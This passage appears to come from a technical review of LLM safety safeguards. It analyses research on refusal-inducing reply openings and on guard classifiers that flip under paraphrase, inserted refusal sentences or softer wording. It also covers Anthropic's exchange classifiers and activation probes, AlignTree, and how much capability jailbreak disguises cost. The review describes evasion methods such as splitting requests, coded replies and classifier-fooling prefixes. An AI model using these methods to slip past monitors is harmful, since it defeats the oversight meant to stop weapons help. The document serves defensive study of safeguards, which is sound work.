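| Form A | 81.9% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Form B | 38.3% | 42.4% | 9.2% |
| Apology | 99.4% | 0.1% | 89.1% |

Changing only those few characters raised the share of harmful replies from 0.2% to 42.4%. The apology produced the most refusals of unsafe requests, but it also made the model refuse most safe ones. Form A improved on the model's usual behaviour for both kinds of request.

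The 42.4% figure probably overstates how much usable help the model gave. WildGuard, the classifier that judged the replies, had no category for partial compliance, and it also labeled replies harmful when they only began to comply or only repeated the request.

Wang and colleagues trace the effect of such openings to the training data. The everyday word opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts in one stage of Olmo's training. After form A, the model typically began to reason about the request and noted that it was dangerous, whereas after form B it tended to go straight to an answer. To show that training data can create such a cue, they replaced the word with "chicken" throughout that stage's data and retrained the model. Opening a reply with "chicken" then raised the retrained model's maths score to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data.

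They did not run a similar experiment for refusals, so the link between refusals and particular training texts remains a correlation. Form A also does not make every base model safer. A similar opening made two Qwen3 base models refuse unsafe requests less often. Apologetic and agreeable openings had much the same effects in those models as in Olmo.

Olmo's results suggest that safety training isn't the only source of refusals. With no opening supplied, the base model refused 56.3% of unsafe requests and only 5.5% of safe ones, so it could already tell many of them apart. But this ability may come indirectly from other models' safety training. The base model's training data contained passages worded like a chatbot's refusal and reasoning texts written by models such as Gemini, whose developers had trained them to refuse.

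On this evidence, safety training mainly makes refusals more reliable. A base model may begin its reply in a way that leads to a refusal or to an answer, and safety training makes the first kind of opening much more likely. This agrees with what Qi and colleagues found in 2024. It also explains why a prefill is so effective, since it replaces the opening that safety training would have made likely to lead to a refusal.

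The same results complicate Kwon's control, which treats a base model as having no refusal mechanism to suppress. If Qwen2.5's base models also learned to refuse from their training data, the control rules out only a mechanism created by later safety training. Testing a base model trained on text without refusals or chatbot output would settle the question for both studies.

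## External classifiers faced with small changes of wording

An external classifier outputs only a label, so it has no opening words that could lead the rest of a reply away from a refusal. Small changes of wording can still change that label. How much protection the classifier adds depends on whether this happens on the same inputs that the model fails to refuse.

### From a score to a block

Most guard models are language models trained to answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The system can use the probability of the "unsafe" token as a score and block prompts that score above a threshold. To choose the threshold, an operator can run the guard on ordinary harmless prompts and find the score that only 1% of them exceed. If an edit lowers a harmful prompt's score from 0.95 to 0.85, the guard still blocks the prompt at a threshold of 0.8 but lets it through at 0.9. A comparison of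 two guards is therefore fair only if their thresholds produce the same rate of false alarms.

A guard has its own weights and training examples, and it learned to label text rather than to answer it. An edit can therefore defeat the model and leave the guard's verdict unchanged, or the reverse. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for how much this helps. If the model fails on a share p₁ of harmful inputs and the guard on a share p₂, the share that gets past both is

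p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. In the ten-step example, ρ is about 0.6; if the failures were independent, it would be zero. The formula applies only when both safeguards face the same inputs. Attacking each one separately, with prompts designed against it alone, doesn't reveal ρ.

### Paraphrases of the same reply

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested whether guards give the same verdict on replies with the same meaning. It used six open guards, with one small and one large version each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, replied to prompts from ToxiGen, a data set about hateful language. The same model then paraphrased each reply and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning. The guards' scores in this study run the other way, from 0 for unsafe to 1 for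 safe, with the boundary at 0.5.

Some safety scores varied widely with the wording of the refusal or the prompt before it. One guard gave a plain refusal 0.98 and another refusal 0.41, so it labelled the second unsafe. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every version of the human-written refusals an average score of at least 0.95, but its score for a polite suggestion to change the subject fell by as much as 0.98 after certain prompts. The guard is supposed to classify only the reply, so the prompt evidently affected the score.

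Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip when at least one paraphrase of a reply received a different label from the original. Of the replies that a guard first rated confidently safe (0.75 or higher), fewer than 1% flipped, compared with between 36% and 75% of those it rated confidently unsafe (0.25 or lower). The chance of a flip grows with the number of paraphrases, so these rates don't show how often a single paraphrase changes the label. The unsafe groups also seem to be small, since one guard's rate of 35.71% matches five flips out of 14.

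Some of the flips may also be correct, because the paraphrase may have changed the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the model used to compare meanings accepted about 10% of the pairs that people did not consider equivalent, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. A very high confidence threshold raised this to 92%, but the model then found only 6.5% of the true paraphrases. The share of accepted pairs that were equivalent was probably higher in the experiment itself, where most candidates were deliberate paraphrases. But in one published pair, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence is milder because it allows authorised people in. If the paraphrasing model often softened hateful text, that would help explain why so many more flips went from unsafe to safe.

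### Training a guard to give consistent scores

To make the scores more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to give all versions of a reply the same score. The training minimises

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

where pᵢ is the score of version i and p̂ is a shared target. It needs no human labels, so the choice of target determines what the guard learns. Suppose four versions score 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.95. Their mean is about 0.53, which would teach the guard to call all four safe because of one high score. Pinneri and Louizos instead use the 25th percentile when a few scores are unusually high, which here gives about 0.37. When a few scores are unusually low they use the 75th percentile, and otherwise the 40th.

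Training towards the mean or the median reduced the guards' accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of labelled replies, while training towards the new target raised it by about 1.6 percentage points on average. The headline measure of flips fell from 36% to 15%, but it is an unweighted average over three bands of confidence, so it also changes when replies move between bands. Making the guards less confident lowered it to 21% without changing any labels, so the flip rates on either side of the 0.5 boundary are more informative.

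| Guard | First rated unsafe: before | After training | First rated safe: before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% | 36.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% | 46.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% | 65.3% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% | 35.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

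Training reduced the inconsistency, but a third to two thirds of the replies first rated unsafe still had at least one paraphrase that the guard rated safe. Flips from safe to unsafe became more common in five of the six guards.

### A refusal sentence inside a harmful reply

Paraphrasing changes many words at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affects a guard's verdict. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) made a single, controlled edit to harmful replies, adding one sentence that declines the request and leaving every other word in place. The replies were still harmful, so the correct label did not change.

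They tested nine guards from six families by adding each of three refusal sentences at three positions in the reply. The failure rate is the share of all harmful replies for which at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. As controls, they added sentences that introduced the requested information, mentioned safety, or stated that Paris is the capital of France. The table gives the results for 282 harmful replies from WildGuardTest, a public test set. The last column is the failure rate for refusal sentences at the start of the reply, divided by the share of harmful replies that the guard caught before any sentence was added.

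| Guard | Start | Middle | End | Controls at start | Caught replies lost at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 18.9% | 19.6% | 0.7% | 56% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 9.3% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 29% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 7.8% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 8.5% | 23.8% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 2.8% | 10.6% | 4.3% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 4.3% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 12% |
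| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 7% |

The other two guards, both from Nvidia's Nemotron family, failed on 5.6% and 4.9% of the replies when the sentence came first, close to their control rates of 5.3% and 3.6%. The effect is therefore large in WildGuard and clear in the smaller guards, but barely exceeds the controls in Qwen3Guard 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B. Feng and colleagues report controls only for the start of the reply, so how much of the effect at the end comes from the refusal is less certain. The end position matters most for Llama Guard 3 1B. When a refusal was added at the end of replies in a second test set, Aegis2, this guard missed 80% of the harmful replies it had caught before.

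Complete refusals had more effect than fragments. In WildGuard, the first two words of one refusal sentence changed 4.6% of the verdicts, and the whole sentence changed 21.4%. Verdicts sometimes changed even when the guard did not mistake the whole reply for a refusal. Five of the guards also label whether a reply refuses, and this label changed along with only 19% of the changed safety verdicts in Qwen3Guard 8B, compared with 62% in WildGuard.

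Feng and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled harmless. In GuardReasoner's, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. A guard can therefore do well in training by treating a refusal as proof that the rest of the reply is safe. The training data for the two Nemotron guards has more varied safe replies, such as warnings and offers of other help, which makes refusal wording a less useful shortcut.

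The pattern across guards fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the guards also differ in size and design. The training data for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard is not public. Retraining WildGuard on its original data plus harmful replies that contain refusals would test the explanation directly.

Feng and colleagues instead searched for the attention heads and MLP neurons behind the shortcut and switched them off. Averaged over seven guards, the failure rate at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Part of this improvement seems to come from the guards flagging more text of every kind. Llama Guard 3 1B's reported scores imply that its false alarms rose from about 6% to 12% of harmless replies. In WildGuard, the failure rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, while false alarms rose only from about 2% to 3%.

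### From replies to prompts

Both studies edited replies, so their results apply most directly to output filters. Users can word a prompt however they like, but they can influence the reply only through the model. The refusal shortcut has no obvious counterpart in prompts, which seldom contain refusals. Sensitivity to paraphrase is more likely to carry over to prompts, since the same guards often screen both.

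Other work shows that guards can be sensitive to text irrelevant to safety. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that five guards changed some verdicts when their input included even one harmless, irrelevant document. Hackett, Birch and colleagues found in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025) that character-level changes to prompts often evaded several widely used detectors.

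### The same rewordings given to a model and four guards

None of these studies shows whether the model would have refused the inputs the guard missed. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested this by giving the same prompts to the safety-trained model Gemma 4 31B and to four guards.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared three versions of each. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it in the harshest terms. One of the three was the original request, and a language model wrote the other two. The model rewrote whole sentences rather than changing single words, and the indirect versions are about twice as long as the direct ones. Two people checked 100 of the sets. One judged that 97% of them kept the same request, and the other judged that all of them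 did. They usually agreed that the indirect version was the least explicit, but often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one.

Gemma answered each prompt eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if any of the eight replies gave harmful help. At its threshold, each guard flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. The table shows how many requests each safeguard stopped.

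| | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B refused | 47% | 89% | 98% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B flagged | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B flagged | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard flagged | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B flagged | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Gemma and all four guards stopped fewer requests when the wording was softer. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict, stopped more of the indirect requests than Gemma did, and the other two guards stopped fewer. The guards are matched with one another for false alarms but not with Gemma, because the comparison doesn't include how often Gemma refuses harmless prompts. Judging Gemma on eight replies instead of one also makes it look weaker.

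Gemma refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request and agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of the 344. People who checked a sample of 200 answers rated nearly all of them harmful. These flips are therefore stronger evidence than Heverin's, where a reworded request sometimes asked for less.

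For 321 of the 344 requests, Llama Guard 3 missed a version that Gemma answered. The count was 245 for Qwen3Guard, 177 for WildGuard and 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Results were similar with Qwen3-32B as the protected model. Qwen3-32B answered 470 requests only when the wording was softer, and the best guard missed 195 of them.

### How far the failures overlap

All four guards did worse on the requests that Gemma answered than on those it refused. Among the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those it answered. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the figures were 63% and 55%. When the results for the four guards were pooled, the same difference appeared in all eight categories of harm, which counts against the possibility that Gemma answered the milder requests and the guards flagged the more serious ones.

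With these figures, Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula gives a ρ of about 0.3 for Gemma paired with Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard, 0.16 with WildGuard and 0.08 with gpt-oss-safeguard. With Qwen3Guard, about 252 of the 647 indirect requests got past both safeguards, compared with 205 if the failures had been independent. The correlation matters, but each safeguard's own weakness on indirect requests explains most of the 252.

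The paper's title also overstates the duplication for some guards. Among indirect requests, Gemma answered 34% of those flagged by Qwen3Guard and 49% of those flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard, so flagging them added protection. On blunt requests, nearly every flag was redundant because Gemma refused almost everything.

When Karne lowered the thresholds until the guards flagged 10% of harmless prompts, WildGuard's misses fell from 177 to 39, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. The results also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the thresholds. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the original harmless prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from a second collection of real conversations. Resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of that second collection raised WildGuard's misses from 177 to 258.

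Combining two guards helped little. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, each at its own threshold, together missed 108 of the 344 but flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

### Bluntness as a sign of harm

Karne then examined Qwen3Guard's activations to find the reason. The average difference between its activations on the blunt and indirect versions gives a direction for explicitness. Karne added this difference to the activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered, without changing the text. The guard then flagged 100% of these requests, up from 26%. Adding random directions of the same size left the share at 26%.

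A direction computed from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests had almost the same effect, raising the share to 96%. The guard therefore seems to treat bluntness as evidence of harm. Karne applied the direction only to harmful requests, so the test doesn't show whether bluntness alone would make the guard flag a request. It probably wouldn't, since the unmodified guard flagged only 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, many of which are blunt.

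If guards rely on explicitness, training on several wordings of the same request should help. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time to give a 1% false alarm rate.

| Training data | Indirect requests flagged, of those Gemma answered | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
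| Harmful requests as first written | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| As above, with alarming words in some harmless requests and a penalty for changed scores on them | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Trained on only harmful requests in three wordings, the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same wordings largely removed that error. This result resembles López-Ávila and colleagues' finding that a model needs examples from both sides of the boundary.

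The type of harmless example in the training data also affects detection. When Karne added safe prompts from OR-Bench that sound harmful to the data containing harmful requests in their original wording, detection of the indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%. The OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect, so the guard seems to have learned to associate indirect phrasing with safety.

The same language model wrote the training and test versions, so the guard may have partly learned that model's style. But training on both kinds of request in three wordings also raised the average detection rate on 24 unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts from 44% to 55%, so some of the improvement is more general.

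### Prompts designed to defeat the model

Guards do better when the prompt still states the harmful request openly. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated search that added fluent text to 100 unchanged harmful requests until Vicuna 7B, an older model with weak safety training, answered. The search was also designed to get past an 8-billion-parameter guard, but the guard still blocked 96% of the resulting prompts, compared with 98% of the original requests. The guard reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%.

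A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time despite the guard and with a thirtieth of the search effort. This fits Karne's result. Rewriting can remove the explicit words that added text leaves for the guard to detect. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so the comparison only suggests this explanation.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, found similar variation across more attacks. They collected prompts designed to defeat several models and ran them through six filters. Llama Guard flagged 96% of plain harmful prompts and between 43% and 100% of the altered prompts aimed at Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the attack. The rate was lowest for an attack that disguised the request as a programming task. When Llama Guard also checked the replies to those disguised requests, only 20% got past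 both checks.

Xin and colleagues conclude that filters are currently winning, but their comparison favours the filters because the attacks were not designed to evade them. Their pass rate, however, makes the filters look worse, because it counts every prompt that a filter missed, even if the model refused it. For example, 12% of the prompts from one attack passed Llama Guard, although that attack never succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B.

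The classifiers' false alarm rates also differed too much for a fair ranking. Llama Guard flagged 6% of harmless prompts on similar topics, and OpenAI's o3, used as a filter, flagged 14%. PromptGuard detected nearly every attack, but it also flagged every harmless prompt.

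## Combining an external classifier with the model's own activations

The protected model has to interpret a disguised request to answer it, so its activations may contain information that is hard to recover from the text alone. Anthropic used both the text and the activations in a system that screens conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of this system.

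### Judging the prompt and the reply together

The first version, from 2025, used two external classifiers, one to read the prompt and one to read the reply as the model generated it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic conversations based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the two classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by 23.7%.

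Later testing found two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the two classifiers. In one, the attacker split a request into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer text, and the model put them together when it replied. In the other, the model wrote its answer in code words or metaphors, so the reply looked harmless to anyone who had not read the prompt. The harm depended on how the prompt and the reply fitted together, which neither classifier could check.

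An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the reply together. It first assesses the prompt, then reassesses the conversation every few tokens as the reply grows. A request scattered across the prompt often becomes recognisable once the model begins to reassemble it, and the prompt can reveal what code words in the reply mean. Cunningham and colleagues needed no new training because their existing prompt classifier also worked on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier is still smaller than the model it protects, so a disguise that only the larger model can decode might get past it.

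### Thirteen failures and two failures

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for a method that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted it as a serious failure when one method worked on more than five of the eight questions. An answer qualified only if language models judged that it contained at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

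| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

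The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. At the old rate, the expected number of failures in 226,000 attempts is

λ = 226 × 13/695 ≈ 4.2

and the probability of seeing two or fewer is

e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 0.21

If the new classifier were no better, a result this good would therefore occur by chance about one time in five. Allowing for uncertainty in the old rate raises that chance to about one in four.

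The three later systems all judge the reply together with the prompt, and the evidence is stronger when they are combined. They had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, a split of failures at least this favourable to them would occur about 4% of the time. The differences among the three could easily be chance. If the final system had failed at the same rate as the two classifiers in sequence, it would have had 1.7 failures on average, and one or none about half the time.

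These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but testers refine one method over many attempts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the separate classifiers to Claude Opus 4 with the exchange classifier. In the last two rounds, testers received practice questions with scoring guides, which probably made those systems easier to break and may hide some of the improvement.

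Testers also needed more time to get past the exchange classifier. Four methods drew answers to all eight questions from the model behind the separate classifiers, and testers reported spending 27 hours on average to find them. Only one method did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

### A probe that scores every token

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues turned to a linear probe on the protected model. At token t, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

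pₜ = σ(zₜ), where zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is a single vector containing the activations from all the model's layers, w and b are learned, and σ converts the score zₜ into a number between 0 and 1. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

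A single token can receive a high score by accident, so during training the probe uses the average over 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 10. The average is −1.25, which gives a probability of 0.22, although the highest-scoring token alone would give almost 1. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 give 0.73. In live use, the software instead uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

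The training labels create another difficulty. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins with harmless text. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat such openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each token by

exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

where the sum runs over all the scored positions s in the exchange. If an opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 3, the opening receives less than 0.1% of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any passage that the probe confidently rates as harmful.

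The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used in training. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a classifier about a third of that size. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

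The probe was trained on another classifier's scores, so it predicts what that classifier would label harmful. Like Yin and colleagues' detector and Kwon's probe at the end of the prompt, it can signal harm even when the model is about to comply.

### Why the two work better together

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to an external classifier and combines the two scores:

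z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

Suppose the system refuses when z is above 1. If an edit lowers the classifier's score to −1 but leaves the probe's at 4, z is 1.75 and the system still refuses.

Combining an external classifier with a probe on the model's own activations helps only if the two tend to fail on different exchanges. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than either alone, and fewer than the two external classifiers combined. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights on the same attacks they used for the comparison, but equal weights did almost as well, so this probably made little difference.

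The first stage can have a low threshold because a false alarm there takes extra computing time but doesn't cause a refusal. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%.

The earlier sequence of two classifiers uses about 43% of the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on all traffic. The small classifier, which reads everything, accounts for 33%, and the Haiku classifier, which reads a tenth of the traffic, accounts for 10%. The final system uses about 5.5%, an eighth as much as the earlier sequence, because the probe needs almost no compute. Compared with the original exchange classifier, compute fell more than 40-fold, although updating the classifier and its software alone gave a threefold reduction.

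The classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough has to defeat only the probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. The experiments with added text give some reason to doubt this, because automated searches found suffixes that shifted activations along the refusal direction. But those searches used the model's weights, which users of a commercial service do not have, and this probe may not depend on that direction.

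### An earlier version that experts broke

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours, but no method that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model.

Another version of the *Constitutional Classifiers++* abstract, on the conference website, presents the two classifiers in sequence as the production-grade system and makes the same claim for them, that no attack answered all eight questions in comparable detail. But the full paper reports that experts outside the reward programme did find such attacks on that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean record may therefore reflect the limits of the programme as well as the strength of the safeguard.

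Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% as its refusal rate on harmless queries and calls this an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. In the paper, 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, so it includes any real attacks. The drop is about a third when measured against the researchers' rebuilt version of the separate classifiers, which refused 0.073%. The two classifiers in sequence refused 0.036%, less than the final system.

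### AlignTree

A system can also combine several signals from the protected model without an external classifier. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) computes two kinds of score from a prompt's activations. The first measures the last token's activation along the refusal direction in every layer. The second comes from support vector machines, classifiers that can separate harmful from harmless activations with a curved boundary, whereas a linear probe's boundary is always flat. *AlignTree* trains one of these machines for each of eight token positions in every layer and keeps the most accurate. A random forest of 50 small decision trees then uses all the scores to classify the prompt.

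They tested nine open models, with and without the support vector machines. The table shows how often requests for malware succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Refusal direction only | Full AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 91% | 89% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 8% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 5% | 5% |
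| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 28% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% | 21% | 10% |

Goren and colleagues caution that AlignTree depends heavily on how well the underlying model's safety training worked. This fits the results for the refusal direction alone in Qwen2.5 0.5B. Without a defence, that model answered 91% of the malware requests, so its refusal signal was probably too weak to be useful. The full system reduced that rate to 4%, which means the activations still distinguished many harmful requests that the undefended model did not refuse.

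Weak safety training doesn't explain where the full system fails. The system barely helped the two smallest Gemma models, although with no defence both answered far fewer malware requests than Qwen2.5 0.5B. Adding the support vector machines made the defence worse in the two smallest Llama models. In Gemma 3 4B, the support vector machines alone reduced successful malware requests to 6%, but also blocked every harmless question.

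The full system caused almost no additional refusals on four sets of everyday reasoning questions, but this is an easy test because those questions seldom sound harmful. Two of the four attack tests were also easier than they look, because the random forest had trained on other examples of the same attacks.

Goren and colleagues also ran an attack that searches for a suffix for each of 39 prompts. It succeeded four or five times against each of the three undefended models and never against AlignTree. They did not run a guard model such as Llama Guard for comparison, so the study can't show whether internal signals beat an external classifier.

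### What a disguise costs the model

An edit that gets a request past both safeguards may also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's accuracy above guessing and the second about half.

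If every disguise were this costly, attackers would gain little from a successful one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 attacks on newer Claude models. Nineteen used ciphers, and the others used methods such as role-play and added text. The researchers applied them to harmless questions from five biology and science tests and calculated the relative loss

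1 − A / A₀

where A is the accuracy with the attack and A₀ the accuracy without it. For both, they used the best result from ten ways of asking the question. The table gives accuracy on two of the tests, averaged over the attacks, and the average relative loss on all five.

| Model | GPQA, plain | GPQA, with attack | WMDP biology, plain | WMDP biology, with attack | Average loss, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
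| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 85.5% | 73.8% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 86.4% | 77.8% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 88.7% | 83.5% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 7.7% |

The performance loss shrinks as models improve. At maximum thinking, almost two thirds of Opus 4.6's remaining loss came from a single test, on planning DNA cloning experiments. Without that test, its average loss would be 3.5%. Much of the improvement probably comes from better decoding, since Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Losses tended to be larger for attacks that added more text and for tests that required more reasoning.

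The method may underestimate how much accuracy models lose when a question is disguised. In the two-step versions of the test, the answer options came in plain text after the disguised question, so a model that had not decoded the question could still choose a plausible option. Someone who wants harmful instructions has no such list to offer the model. Correcting for guessing makes the trend across models steeper, though. On GPQA, Haiku 4.5 lost 64% of its accuracy above guessing, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 8%.

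Disguising longer tasks may still make a model perform worse on them. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked through biology tasks with tools and other agents. Nine attacks reduced its score by 40% on average. The model was supposed to keep working in cipher, but with every cipher it wrote some of its steps in plain text, where a monitor could have flagged them. The result therefore doesn't show how much the score would have fallen if the model had disguised every step.

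### An attack that leaves the question readable

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated search for text that, when placed before a request, makes a classifier rate the exchange as harmless. The search needs no access to the classifier's weights. The request stays in plain language, so the model has nothing to decode. This disguise reduced the model's accuracy less than any other in the study. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy, and prefixes that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not cause a larger loss.

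Zhu and colleagues also ran the attack with 25 harmful biology prompts on three protected models and scored the exchanges with Anthropic's deployed classifier. Between 23 and 25 of the prompts (92% to 100%) passed. They conclude that developers should not count on attacks to make a model less capable.

One effective attack is enough to support that conclusion. The 92% to 100% figure includes any exchanges in which the model refused, so it is not a rate of harmful answers. The accuracy figures come from harmless questions, which give the model no reason to refuse. The study therefore shows that an attacker can get past the external classifier with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show how often the model still refused. It also reports no separate result for the probe.

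### Changes since January 2026

Anthropic has continued to replace and adjust these safeguards. Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocked the attack technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks variations that attackers develop afterwards.

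*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to avoid false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The drop in blocks alone isn't enough to tell whether the system also misses more harmful requests. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity attack for the later Fable 5.1.

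A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Cunningham and colleagues warned that software faults can be as useful to an attacker as a flaw in the classifier. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a larger gap in coverage, with Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

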